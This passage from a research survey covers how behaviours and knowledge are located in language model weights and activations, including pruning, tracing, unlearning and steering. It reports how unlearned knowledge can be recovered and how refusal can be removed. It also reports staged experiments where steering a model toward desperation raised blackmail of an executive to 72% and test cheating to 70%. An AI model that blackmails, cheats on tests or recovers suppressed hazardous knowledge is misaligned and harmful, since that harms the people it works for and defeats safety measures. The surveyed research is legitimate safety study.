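Zheng and colleagues got a clearer answer by building models with some layers from the strict model and the rest from the loose one. With layers numbered from 0, exchanging layers 0 to 15 or 48 to 63 had almost no effect on how many programs ran out of time. Exchanging layers 16 to 47 reproduced the full difference between the models, or slightly more, and layers 24 to 31 alone produced about half of it. They tested both sufficiency and necessity by putting loose layers into the strict model and strict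 layers into the loose one. The hybrids still solved between 32.8% and 37.4% of the problems, so general damage cannot explain the result.

Half the network is a broad location, and the eight layers that produced half the effect are only a somewhat narrower one. But the study does distinguish how much training changed a layer from how much that change affected the behaviour. The outer layers changed about as much as the middle ones, yet their changes made almost no difference to this behaviour. Ranking layers by how much they changed would have put layers 24 to 36, which include those eight, slightly ahead, but it would not have shown that most of the outer layers hardly mattered.

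### Forgetting a task and recovering it

A behaviour spread over many layers could still have a fixed place in weight space, if restoring it always meant moving within the same few directions. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko (2026), in *Recoverable but Not Stationary*, tested this idea by making a network lose a task and then relearn it:

1. Train a small transformer, with about 500,000 parameters, to copy, reverse, sort and do modular addition on sequences of digits.
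2. Continue training on one task alone until the network gets much worse at another.
3. Train it briefly on all four tasks again, so that the lost task starts to come back.

The weight change made in step 3 restores the task. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko call this change the recovery displacement, and they measured how much of it lies in various subspaces.

Their main candidate was the task plane, which they built from gradients. A gradient is the direction in weight space in which the training error changes fastest, and it varies with the examples used to compute it. For each task, two to eight directions accounted for most of this variation, very few for a network of this size. The planes for different tasks overlapped by only 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, though random planes would have overlapped by about 0.00006. Even so, accuracy on the worst-affected task fell by 0.56 to 0.95 during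 step 2, even for pairs whose planes overlapped by less than 0.10. The merging survey credits near-perpendicular directions with preventing interference, but they were evidently not enough here, although ten thousand steps of single-task training is a harsher test than adding two task vectors.

Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko repeated the recovery while allowing the weights to move only within a fixed task plane. Unrestricted training brought accuracy on the lost task to 0.30. Training within the plane measured just before recovery brought it to 0.10, and training within the plane measured before the network had forgotten anything brought it to 0.07. The plane turned as the network trained, and its overlap with its starting position fell from 1.0 to between 0.12 and 0.17 in 100 steps.

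Some turning of the gradient is inevitable on any curved surface. Suppose a network has two weights, x and y, and its error is 5x² + ½y². The gradient is (10x, y), which is (10, 1) at the point (1, 1). A training step of 0.05 times the gradient leads to (0.5, 0.95), where the gradient is (5, 0.95), and the next leads to (0.25, 0.90), where it is (2.5, 0.90). The angle between the gradient and the x axis has grown from about 6 degrees to 20. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko use a general version of this calculation to explain why no fixed direction captures the recovery. In the example, though, the best setting of the weights is always (0, 0), so the gradient can change direction even when the best setting is fixed.

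They repeated the measurements with low-rank adapters on GPT-2 and the smaller DistilGPT-2, in six runs of 50 recovery steps. The task plane measured just before recovery contained about 15% of the recovery displacement, and the plane from before forgetting contained less than 2%. The subspace spanned by the first ten recovery steps contained about 77%. They conclude that the structure is low-dimensional but moves during training.

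Some of the 77% is guaranteed, because the subspace was built from the first ten steps and the recovery displacement is the sum of all 50, including those ten. A harder test would build the subspace from one recovery run and measure how much of the displacement from another run, using different examples, lies within it.

An experiment in their appendix also points the other way. When they confined training to the task plane in these larger models, accuracy rose by 0.052, almost as much as the 0.060 from unrestricted training. Training confined to the first ten recovery steps gained only 0.012. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko set this result aside on the grounds that such constrained training behaves erratically. But it suggests that the plane contained another way to restore the task, which ordinary training happened not to take. The 15% describes where training went, and the network could evidently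 have regained most of the same accuracy elsewhere. In the small transformer, by contrast, the fixed plane really did prevent most of the recovery. (The gains with adapters were small in any case, since even unrestricted training reached an accuracy of only about 0.10.)

In larger models, even the low rank of the gradients is uncertain. A few dozen gradients can span only a few dozen directions, however many weights the model has, so they may look low-rank only because there are so few of them. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko tested this by replacing each gradient with random noise of the same length and comparing the ranks. In a three-billion-parameter Qwen model, the real gradients from the MLP layers had a clearly lower rank than the noise, but in a seven-billion-parameter one the two ranks were essentially the same.

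The evidence against a fixed task plane therefore comes mainly from small models. It also concerns capabilities, such as sorting digits. A tendency such as flattery might need a simpler change, because a model can often already flatter when prompted to.

### Why random search succeeds

Experiments with random noise suggest that useful weight changes are easy to find. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) made thousands of copies of a trained model, added different noise to the weights of each, kept the copies that did best on a task and combined their answers by vote. Using the best 50 of 2,000 copies, a seven-billion-parameter model scored 70% on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, in 3.2 minutes on a large cluster. Gan and Isola describe trained weights as surrounded by "thickets" of task experts. The method failed on a small version of GPT-2 and on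 untrained networks.

One might expect a random step among billions of weights to be hopeless. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko proved that it isn't, as long as the step is small enough for the task score to change linearly. Let a be the direction that improves the score fastest, with a length ‖a‖ equal to the steepness of the slope, and let each weight receive independent noise with standard deviation σ. The change in score from one random step then has a standard deviation of σ‖a‖, and the expected gain from the best of N steps is about

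σ‖a‖√(2 log N)

where log is the natural logarithm. Take σ = 0.0001 and ‖a‖ = 100. A typical step changes the score by 0.01, up or down. The formula gives 0.037 for the best of 1,000 steps and 0.053 for the best of a million. (It is exact only in the limit, and the true figure for 1,000 steps is about 0.032.)

The number of weights does not appear in the formula. With a million weights, the random step has a length of about 0.1 and the cosine of its angle with a is typically about 0.001. With a billion, the length is about 3.2 and the cosine about 0.00003. The product is about 0.0001 in both cases. *Hyper-ES* (2026) argues that searches of this kind become ineffective in large models because random directions are nearly perpendicular to the best one, but the longer step makes up for this.

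Selecting for one task also does no systematic harm to an unrelated task whose slope b is perpendicular to a, because the winning step moves along b by a random amount that averages zero, however many steps the search tries. In a half-billion-parameter Qwen model, Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko found a roughly linear range around σ = 0.0001. Voting among the best perturbed models in that range raised accuracy on a set of yes-or-no reading questions by about ten points, with little damage to other tasks. On a set of easy science questions, curvature dominated at every scale and the search found nothing useful.

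None of this requires the task to be located in particular weights. The theorem holds for any a, whether it lies along one weight or is spread evenly over a billion, because nearly every smooth score has a slope almost everywhere. Successful random search shows that the slope is steep enough to detect.

The winning steps contain almost no usable information about a. In a model with a billion weights, the best of 1,000 steps has only about one part in 95 million of its squared length along a, and the rest is noise. Two winning steps from separate searches would be almost perpendicular even though both improve the same task, so comparing them would not reveal what they share.

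The improvements also come from different sources. Gan and Isola examined a three-billion-parameter model that reached 86.7% on school maths problems after the search. On 19.0% of the problems, the original model had already found the right answer but had written it in a format the checker rejected. On another 12.3%, its answer had been wrong. A search for noise that improves mathematical ability may therefore find changes that only affect how answers are formatted. *Auditing Neural Thickets with Low-Rank Routes* looked for a small core behind such gains by searching within a few fixed directions. On four sets of Countdown problems, these restricted searches beat the unrestricted one twice and lost twice, which Lžičař counts as evidence against a unique core.

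Random search can provide evidence about location if researchers confine it to different subspaces and compare the results. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko did this with their adapters, using steps of equal length. The best random step improved accuracy by 0.165 in the subspace built from the first ten recovery steps, against 0.023 in the task plane. But researchers can build the better subspace only after the task has begun to recover, so it doesn't help find an unknown behaviour.

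### Different changes with the same effect

Evolution strategies apply random search repeatedly. In each round, the algorithm adds random noise to the weights of several copies of the current model, scores each copy, and moves the model along the score-weighted average of the noise. Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model this way on Sudoku and Countdown, using 30 copies per round. Partway through training, all 30 copies did worse than the model they came from, but the model kept improving.

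Curvature explains how this kind of search can work even when every copy is worse than its parent. Random steps in so many dimensions have almost exactly the same length, so curvature lowers all the copies' scores by a similar amount. If it lowers every score by 5 points while the slope raises one copy's score by 1 and lowers another's by 1, their scores change by −4 and −6. Both copies are worse than their parent, but the difference between them still shows which direction raises the score. With smaller noise, some copies beat their parent, but training was slower in the Sudoku experiment. The search therefore doesn't need copies that improve on the parent, and counting such copies near a model is a poor guide to what it can learn.

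Averaging 30 noise vectors also leaves a lot of noise. In Dailey and colleagues' simplified linear model, an update to seven billion weights moves about 15,000 times as far perpendicular to the gradient as along it, so the resulting task vector would be a poor place to look for what the model has learned.

Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, measured this effect by training a four-billion-parameter model with evolution strategies and with GRPO, a standard form of reinforcement learning that uses gradients. Both raised its accuracy on Countdown from 20.5% to about 75%, through very different changes in the weights:

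| | Evolution strategies | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on Countdown | 75.1% | 74.5% |
| Length of the weight change | 87.28 | 1.00 |
| Weights that barely changed | 3.8% | 88.0% |
| Effective rank of the change | 1,100 | 60 |

Whether learning Countdown requires changing a few weights or nearly all of them therefore depends on the training method. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) raised a model of about eight billion parameters to 91% on school maths problems by using rewards to train only 13 numbers, or 26 bytes. These numbers control a low-rank adapter, which alters whole matrices, so they do not correspond to 13 places in the network. Training on worked examples instead of rewards needed updates 100 to 1,000 times as large to reach the same performance. A change this small must rely on what the model already knew, as with the rank-one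 adapters that gave a model a habit it could describe.

The weight changes from evolution strategies and GRPO were also nearly perpendicular, but this angle cannot show whether the two methods put the same skill in the same place. Hoy and colleagues explain most of the change from evolution strategies, the longer of the two, as a random walk whose expected squared length is α²dT/N for a step size α, d weights, T rounds and N copies per round. Their settings (α = 0.00075, d of about four billion, T = 100 and N = 30) give a length of about 87, almost exactly what they measured. The cosine between the two changes would therefore be only about 1/87, or 0.01, even if the change from evolution strategies contained a complete copy of GRPO's.

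Hoy and colleagues also averaged the two trained models in various proportions and found no sharp drop in accuracy at any proportion. This is also compatible with a shared location, though two separate changes that do not interfere would give the same result. The random walk did reduce general knowledge. After training on four tasks in turn, the model trained with evolution strategies had lost 3.7 points on a general knowledge test, while the GRPO model had gained 0.8.

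## Weights that a behaviour depends on, and the contrast with facts

Evolution strategies and GRPO taught a model to solve the same puzzle but changed its weights in very different ways, so the weights that training changes are a poor guide to the weights that a skill needs. A more direct method is to set some of the trained model's weights to zero and test what it can no longer do. Engineers call this pruning and mostly use it to make networks smaller.

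Researchers had already tied skills to small sets of weights. In 2023, Panigrahi and colleagues recovered more than 95% of a fine-tuned model's performance by copying the fine-tuned values of about 0.01% of its weights into the original model. Wei and colleagues reported in 2024 that a model's safety training depended on less than 3% of its weights. Orgad and colleagues adapted that study's scoring method to look for the weights behind harmful responses, and had to remove only 0.0005% to 0.001% of the model's weights.

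### Scoring a weight

Nobody can delete eight billion weights one at a time and test the model after each deletion. Orgad and colleagues instead estimate the effect of every deletion from a gradient. They take a harmful response that the model has given and calculate the loss L, which is −log p, where p is the probability of that response. The score of a weight W is

I = W × ∂L/∂W

Suppose W is 0.5 and the gradient ∂L/∂W is −0.04. The score is their product, −0.02. Setting the weight to zero changes it by −0.5, which raises the loss by about −0.5 × −0.04 = 0.02 and makes the response about 2% less likely, so this weight supports the harmful response. If the gradient were 0.04, the score would be 0.02, and setting the weight to zero would make the response about 2% more likely. A method that ignored the sign would not distinguish weights that support the response from weights that suppress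 it.

The full procedure has four steps:

1. Collect harmful responses to 412 requests from a copy of the model with its refusals disabled.
2. Score every weight on these responses and list those with the most negative average scores.
3. Score every weight on 412 harmless instructions, this time ignoring the sign, and list the highest scorers.
4. Set to zero every weight that is on the harmful list but not on the harmless one.

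The researchers chose the lengths of the two lists using another 100 harmful requests and a set of trivia questions, aiming to reduce harm as much as possible with little loss of trivia accuracy.

A gradient describes the effect of a small change, but deleting a weight is a large change, so the score can miss weights that compensate for each other. Suppose an output is the smaller of 1 and a + b, with a and b both equal to 1. A small change in either weight leaves the output at 1, so both score zero, yet deleting both would reduce the output to 0. Other weights may therefore contribute even when only a few have high scores.

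### Harmful responses after pruning

The main experiments used Llama 3.1 8B and two Qwen 2.5 models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters. A classifier scored each response from 0 to 1, giving credit for complying and for supplying specific, relevant information. In the hardest tests, which combined an attack with disabled refusals, the three original models scored 0.79, 0.64 and 0.66. Pruning cut these scores by 82%, 95% and 91%, and lowered trivia accuracy by no more than five percentage points. The pruned models, unable to refuse, often answered harmful requests with incoherent or repetitive text.

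Removing randomly chosen weights of similar size from the same matrices had essentially no effect. As a stricter control, Orgad and colleagues kept the top-ranked weights and removed the next-ranked ones. Compared with removing the top-ranked weights, this reduced harm much less in the Qwen models but only somewhat less in Llama, where the set of important weights evidently has no sharp boundary.

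Pruning also reduced harm under five other kinds of attack, but which model benefited most depended on the attack. After fine-tuning on harmless data, which can weaken a model's refusals, the pruned Llama model's harm score was 88% lower than that of an unpruned copy fine-tuned in the same way, while the larger Qwen model's was only 32% lower. Against an attack that relies on very long prompts, the pruned Llama model still scored 0.239, compared with 0.425 for the original, and at one shorter prompt length it scored slightly higher than the original. The pruned Qwen models stayed below 0.05 at every length.

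The weights found using one type of harm also mattered for others. When the researchers used only malware to choose the weights, pruning them also reduced hate speech, adult content and instructions for physical harm. The researchers excluded prompts that belonged to two categories, such as requests for malware that steals personal data when the test concerned privacy. The sets of weights for different types of harm overlapped substantially with each other and hardly at all with the set for trivia. The separation from trivia is partly due to the method, which discards weights that matter for harmless tasks, but the method does not cause the overlap between the harmful sets.

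These weights are few but not close together. Refusal depended on a short run of consecutive layers, whereas producing harmful responses depended on parts spread more widely through the network.

### Producing, refusing and explaining harm

A model that can write malware can usually also recognise a request for malware, refuse it and explain why malware is dangerous. Orgad and colleagues looked for the weights behind each of these abilities separately. Removing the weights for harmful responses left the other abilities largely intact. The pruned models tended to refuse any request that mentioned harm, even a request to explain it, so the researchers had to get past these refusals to find that the models could still explain harm.

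They also report a double dissociation between harmful responses and refusal, in which each survives the removal of the other. The survival of harmful responses is weaker evidence than it sounds. Deleting weights chosen by their scores on refusals had not removed refusal properly, so the researchers instead deleted the weights with the most positive scores on harmful responses. Deleting these weights should make harmful responses more likely, so it is unsurprising that harmful responses survived. The weights deleted to remove refusal also could not overlap with those deleted to remove harmful responses, since no weight has both a strongly positive and a strongly negative score on the same data. The survival of refusal is better evidence, especially as harmful responses also fell in models that could not refuse.

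Wei and colleagues' method also removes refusal, using about 2,600 times as many weights. Orgad and colleagues found an overlap of 0.02% between the two sets in Llama. If this is the Jaccard index they use elsewhere (the number of weights in both sets divided by the number in at least one), the difference in size means the highest possible value is about 0.04%, so about half of the small set lies inside the large one. In that case, the low percentage doesn't show that refusal has no single location.

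The two deletions that removed refusal had different side effects. After the smaller one, models tended to carry out harmful requests when asked to explain why the requests were harmful. After the larger one, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model gave fluent but mistaken explanations, such as that cyberattacks are harmful because they are expensive. In Llama, the researchers could not remove the ability to detect harm without ruining the model's trivia answers and coherence. The abilities are therefore only partly separate, and how separate they are depends on the model.

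### Separation across training stages

Orgad and colleagues suspected that safety training creates the separation between harmful responses and other abilities. They could test this on OLMo 3 7B, an open model, because its developers released copies from successive stages of training. The table gives the largest reduction in the harm score that pruning achieved while lowering trivia accuracy by at most ten percentage points. The researchers did not disable refusals in the three earliest copies.

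| Last training stage completed | Reduction in harm | Reduction with refusals disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 47.1% | |
| Mid-training | 54.7% | |
| Long-context training | 77.6% | |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.4% | 38.5% |
| Preference optimisation | 98.0% | 94.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 99.1% | 95.6% |

Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate example answers, and preference optimisation teaches it to favour the better of two answers. After supervised fine-tuning, pruning worked mostly by making the model refuse more, and much of its effect vanished when refusals were disabled. After preference optimisation, most of the effect remained with refusals disabled. These two results are comparable because the unpruned copies then had similar harm scores, between 0.60 and 0.64.

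Other models fit the same pattern. Mistral 7B Instruct, which was trained to follow instructions but had no explicit safety training, showed a reduction of only 39.7% with its refusals disabled. In the Qwen models, harmful responses were already separable from other abilities after pretraining, but these models also already refused some requests, which suggests that their pretraining data contained examples of refusal. Model size also mattered among the Qwen models with safety training, where harmful responses were inseparable from other abilities at 1.5 billion parameters and most separable at 14 and 32 billion.

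Comparing the OLMo copies does not isolate the cause, because each later copy has had more training of every kind. Orgad and colleagues say a controlled experiment is needed. If their explanation is right, the behaviour depends on a small, removable set of weights partly because developers trained the model against it. An unplanned behaviour that nobody has trained against might be much harder to separate from the rest of the model.

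### Side effects and recovery

Pruning had one side effect that did not show up in general benchmarks. Orgad and colleagues asked the models harmless financial questions, which are close in subject to requests that models learn to refuse. Llama refused 2.3% of them before pruning and 70.1% afterwards. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model still answered nearly all of them, but it began 73.0% of its answers with an apology, which it never did before pruning.

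The researchers then fine-tuned the pruned models on 30 harmful examples, and the models largely regained the ability to produce harmful responses. Thirty examples could not have taught them everything they needed to know about the subjects in the test, so most of that knowledge must have survived. The recovery was incomplete, and some answers copied the form of a harmful response without any usable content. On this evidence, the deleted weights help turn knowledge into a harmful response and do not store most of the knowledge itself. (The same method applied to emergent misalignment found a different set of weights.)

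### Trivia as a comparison

To check whether this method could separate any ability from the rest of a model, Orgad and colleagues also used it on factual knowledge, scoring weights by their effect on the answers to 1,000 trivia questions. This time there was no separation. In all three models, the harm score fell roughly in proportion to trivia accuracy.

The result shows that the method does not isolate every ability it is applied to. It is weaker evidence that facts and harmful responses share weights, because the classifier scores answers higher when they contain specific information. A model that had lost many facts would write vaguer harmful answers and score lower even if the two abilities shared no weights. The test also targeted a thousand questions on many subjects at once, so a single fact might still have its own location.

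### Tracing and editing a single fact

Meng and colleagues developed causal tracing to find where a model recalls a single fact. It is a kind of activation patching:

1. Run the model on "The Space Needle is in the city of" and save its activations. In one example, "Seattle" has a probability of 0.923.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the vectors for "Space Needle". The probability falls to 0.001.
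3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore the saved activations for one token in a few neighbouring layers.
4. Measure how much of the lost probability returns.

If restoring some activations raised the probability to 0.5, the effect would be (0.5 − 0.001) / (0.923 − 0.001), or 54%. On average, the largest effects came from fairly early MLP layers, and Meng and colleagues chose to edit facts in those layers.

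Their editing method, ROME (rank-one model editing), treats the second matrix of an MLP as a lookup table. The vector k that reaches the matrix when the model reads "Space Needle" is the key, and the product Wk is the value that the matrix returns. In its simplest form, an edit that replaces this value with a new one, v, is

W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

Multiplying W′ by k gives Wk + (v − Wk), which is v. The edit also changes the values for other keys that point partly in the same direction as k. If k is (1, 0), the value for a key of (0, 1) stays the same, while the value for a key of (0.6, 0.8) shifts by 60% of the change made for k. ROME limits these side effects by using statistics about the keys that occur in ordinary text. A later method, MEMIT, edits many facts at once and spreads the changes over several layers.

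Both methods work well, and many researchers took this as evidence for the locations that tracing had found. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether editing works better at those locations. They traced 652 facts stored in GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters. ROME and MEMIT typically edit layers 4 to 9 of this model, but tracing placed many of the facts elsewhere, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

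They then used ROME to replace each fact with a false one, repeating the edit at nine different layers. They measured success as the share of the possible increase in the false answer's probability that the edit achieved. For example, an edit that raised the probability from 0.02 to 0.95 would score 0.93 / 0.98, or 95%. If a fact is easiest to change where it is stored, edits should succeed most at the layers with the strongest tracing effects. But the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6, the usual choice, and close to zero at most layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result for each fact raised this to 94.8%.

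These percentages somewhat exaggerate the failure, because average success was above 96% at every layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But this cannot fully explain the result, since Hase and colleagues found the same lack of relationship with other editing methods, measures of success, models and data sets.

A better defence of tracing is that an edit can replace an answer without changing the stored fact. Suppose layer 17 adds 2 units to the score for "Seattle". An edit at layer 6 that adds 5 units to the score for "Paris" changes the answer but leaves layer 17 as it was. Tracing could then correctly locate the stored fact and still be useless for choosing where to edit. This fits Makelov and colleagues' finding that such edits may work through pathways the model does not normally use.

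To test tracing more fairly, Hase and colleagues tried four other editing tasks, including erasing a fact. Tracing results were most closely related to editing success in a task designed to resemble tracing, where the model received the noisy subject and the edit had to restore the right answer. Even there, the choice of layer predicted success much better than tracing did, and editing one fairly early layer for every fact worked better than using tracing to choose the layer.

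Tracing may also misidentify where a fact is stored. It restores activations in several layers at a time, and those activations contain whatever earlier layers have added. A strong effect shows that information about the fact passes through the restored layers, but the weights that supplied it could be in earlier layers.

### Facts spread over many neurons

Deletion is a better test of where a fact is stored, since it adds no competing answer. Shone and Dunlap (2026) switched off neurons in open models for *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from a fellowship programme at the AI company Anthropic. They usually had to switch off many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. The number was between 44 and 273 for 15 of the 18 facts they tested, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026).

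The neurons involved generally represent concepts related to the fact. When the researchers intervened on the neurons that help a model recall who wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model named Jorge Luis Borges instead of Gabriel García Márquez. Borges was also a famous Latin American writer, so the model seems to have kept some of the related concepts and lost the ones that single out García Márquez. An investigator can therefore tell what each neuron contributes even when a fact is spread over many of them.

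By a rough count, one fact about one novel depends on several times as many weights in Llama 3.1 8B as a general tendency to write harmful text. Shone and Dunlap use this model in their main example. Each of its neurons has 12,288 weights of its own, so switching off 44 neurons disables about 540,000 weights. Orgad and colleagues suppressed most harmful responses in the same model by deleting no more than about 80,000.

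The comparison is uneven, because deleting whole neurons is much cruder than picking individual weights by gradient. A search over individual weights might find a smaller set for a fact too. But the difference also has a plausible explanation. A model uses the same knowledge of chemistry or programming whether it answers a student or a criminal, so a tendency to answer harmful requests may need only a small part that makes this knowledge available. To recall a fact, the model has to combine several clues, each of which it also uses for other facts.

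### Unlearning that hides knowledge

Developers may want to delete knowledge from a model, such as information that would help someone break into computer systems. Unlearning methods attempt this by training a finished model further, usually on text about the unwanted subject. If facts are spread over many shared neurons, removing them would require large changes to the model, so a method that changes it only slightly probably doesn't remove them.

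Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined public models that had gone through unlearning for cybersecurity. On the usual multiple-choice exam, some of these models score close to the 25% expected from guessing. Shone and Dunlap also compared the probabilities each model gave to the full text of the four answers, without answer letters. 凤凰网 reports that 14 of the 23 models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning. A model can sometimes pick the right answer from its wording alone, so this test probably overstates what the models still know.

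Interventions on the models provide stronger evidence. In several models, the researchers restored a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their state before unlearning, and some of the suppressed answers ranked first again. With two unlearning methods, cybersecurity questions shifted the model's activations in one direction. Removing this shift raised the share of right answers ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%. Removing a single direction cannot supply hundreds of facts about cybersecurity, so the models must have retained them.

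Unlearning had hidden the answers in two main ways. Four methods let the model work out the answer in its middle layers and then suppressed it near the output, by greatly increasing the activity of neurons that were already active on every kind of text. Other methods, including those that looked most successful on the multiple-choice exam, made cybersecurity text trigger a disruption in the model's calculations. Shone and Dunlap conclude that most of the methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it. In the nine models that failed the ranking test, the knowledge may be gone, or it may be hidden in a way that ranking does not reveal.

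Tests that don't examine a model's internals also suggest that facts can remain after unlearning. In 2024, Deeb and Roger fine-tuned models on some of the facts that unlearning was supposed to have removed, then asked about other facts that could not be inferred from them. Accuracy on those other facts returned to 88% of its original level. A controlled study at Microsoft found that models often still revealed supposedly forgotten facts when researchers changed the questions and prompted the models strategically (Hughes, 2026, *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember*). The researchers recovered the facts in up to 84.3% of tests, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026).

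The small set of neurons that reverses unlearning therefore suppresses the knowledge rather than storing it. Researchers could find these neurons by comparing the model with its version from before unlearning. To delete the knowledge, they would have to change the neurons that supply it, many of which also serve harmless purposes. For example, Shone and Dunlap found one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that helps the model name both John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and the John to whom Christians attribute the fourth Gospel.

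## Directions in activation space

Shone and Dunlap removed a single direction, which brought back many of the answers that unlearning had hidden. Many researchers expect character traits, emotions and other properties to have their own directions. This expectation, called the linear representation hypothesis, underlies most work on steering.

### Three claims in one hypothesis

Applied to a property such as flattery, the hypothesis combines three claims:

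- A researcher can read the property linearly. For some direction w, the readout w·h of the activations h predicts whether the model is flattering the user.
- A researcher can change the property by adding some vector v to the activations.
- The same vector does both, so w and v point the same way.

The first claim does not imply the second, since later layers may ignore information that a probe can read. The third can also fail when the other two hold. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) includes the further assumption that activations are a sum of concept directions,

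h = β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + …

where each β is the strength of one concept. If the directions are perpendicular and have length 1, the readout along d₁ is β₁, and adding d₁ raises β₁ by 1, so one vector does both jobs. Now suppose that d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0.6, 0.8). Adding d₁ still raises only β₁, but the readout along d₁ is β₁ + 0.6β₂, which mixes the two concepts. The vector that reads β₁ alone is (1, −0.75), which is 37 degrees away from d₁.

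Park and colleagues published a formal version of the hypothesis in 2024 that allows for this. *From Weights to Activations* explains that they defined linearity separately for reading and steering, then connected the two definitions through a "causal inner product", a different way of measuring angles. According to *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026), concepts that do not logically interfere with each other are perpendicular under this measure. Researchers who reuse a probe as a steering vector usually make the stronger assumption that the two vectors coincide in ordinary geometry.

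### Building and using a direction

The standard construction subtracts one average from another. If μ₁ is the mean activation on examples with the behaviour and μ₀ the mean on examples without it, then

v = (μ₁ − μ₀) / ‖μ₁ − μ₀‖

Dividing by the length of the difference gives v a length of 1. The two usual interventions are

steering: h′ = h + αv

projecting out: h′ = h − (h·v)v

Suppose a layer has two neurons. Two flattering answers give activations of (4, 5) and (6, 7), with a mean of (5, 6), and two plain answers give (1, 3) and (3, 1), with a mean of (2, 2). The difference between the means is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives v = (0.6, 0.8). The flattering answers have readouts of 6.4 and 9.2, and the plain answers have readouts of 3 and 2.6. A new input with activations (2, 1) has a readout of 2, which is closer to those of the plain answers. Steering it with α = 5 changes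 the activations to (5, 5) and the readout to 7. Projecting v out of the original activations instead gives (0.8, −0.6) and a readout of 0.

The best-known use of projection concerns refusal, which Arditi and colleagues suppressed in 2024 by removing a single direction.

As with weight differences, v also reflects any other difference between the two sets of examples, such as length. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) points out that this can happen even when the model represents the target concept linearly.

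### Persona vectors

In 2025, Chen and colleagues automated the construction for character traits, among them evil, sycophancy and hallucination, and called the results persona vectors. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, follow the same procedure with small changes:

1. Write instructions that ask for the trait, and others that ask for its opposite.
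2. Collect the model's answers under both. Twenty questions and five phrasings of the instruction give 100 answers for the trait.
3. Have another model score each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and discard answers that fail on either.
4. Average the residual stream over the words of each remaining answer, and subtract the mean for the opposite from the mean for the trait.

Chen and colleagues used the vectors to steer models, filter training data and monitor fine-tuning. According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), the vectors predicted the character changes produced by narrow fine-tuning, and subtracting them suppressed those changes. The paper suggests that this works because fine-tuning can in effect add a constant vector b to the residual stream, which raises the readout along v by b·v. In the two-neuron layer, a b of (1, 2) would raise the flattery readout by 2.2.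 A developer could measure this shift before the model misbehaves, but only for traits that already have a vector.

Stickland and colleagues found in 2024 that steering also modestly reduced performance on other tasks. Strong steering makes text incoherent, so Moskvoretskii and colleagues set the strength low enough to avoid this. Fierro and Roger compared persona vectors with weight differences and found that persona vectors can generalise poorly to new kinds of question.

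To find out when these directions first appear, Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted vectors for four traits from 17 stages in the pretraining of OLMo 3 7B. Usable vectors existed after 0.22% of pretraining, and even these could steer the finished chat model. Evil reached its full effect early, but humour had barely emerged by the end. Preference optimisation weakened the evil and sycophancy vectors without disabling them. This is the stage after which Orgad and colleagues could separate harmful responses from other abilities. Most results were similar in a second model, Apertus 8B, but evil vectors extracted before the late stages of pretraining had almost no effect on its chat version.

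The earliest vectors had a cosine of only about 0.3 with the final ones. This is far above chance in a space of thousands of dimensions, but a push along an early vector moves the activations only about 30% as far in the final vector's direction as an equal push along the final vector would. Either that smaller movement is enough to change the trait, or the rest of the early vector also affects it. The effect also varied widely. On prompts like those used to build it, the evil vector raised the average score by 11.2 points out of 100, with a standard deviation of 26.5. Unsteered answers scored close to zero, so a minority of strongly affected answers probably accounts for much of the average.

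### Emotions that change several behaviours

In the most detailed successor, *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words. They computed a direction for each emotion by averaging the activations on its stories and subtracting the mean across emotions. To reduce the influence of content unrelated to emotion, they also projected out the main directions along which activations varied on emotionally neutral text.

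The researchers then tested the vectors on behaviours that matter for safety. In one staged scenario, the model reads company emails showing that an executive plans to wipe it and is having an affair. Adding the "desperate" vector, at 5% of the typical length of the activations, led to blackmail in 72% of runs. Subtracting it, or adding the "calm" vector, reduced the rate to 0%. In programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass, changing the strength of the desperate vector from −10% to +10% raised the rate of cheating from about 5% to 70%. The cheating transcripts often showed no sign of emotion, so someone reading only the text would have missed the cause.

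These effects are large, but the directions are not specific to single behaviours. The "desperate" vector affects both blackmail and cheating, while the "happy", "loving" and "calm" vectors all increase sycophancy. Subtracting any of these three reduces sycophancy but also makes the model harsher, so the intervention is not specific to sycophancy. The emotions seem to be general-purpose components involved in many behaviours, rather like the transistors in Jonas and Kording's chip.

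Larger collections of vectors also have structure. In Sofroniew and colleagues' set, the main axis of variation ran from unpleasant to pleasant emotions and accounted for 26% of the variance. A second axis ran roughly from calm to intense and accounted for 15%. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) found low-dimensional structure among directions for 275 characters, including an axis for the usual helpful assistant.

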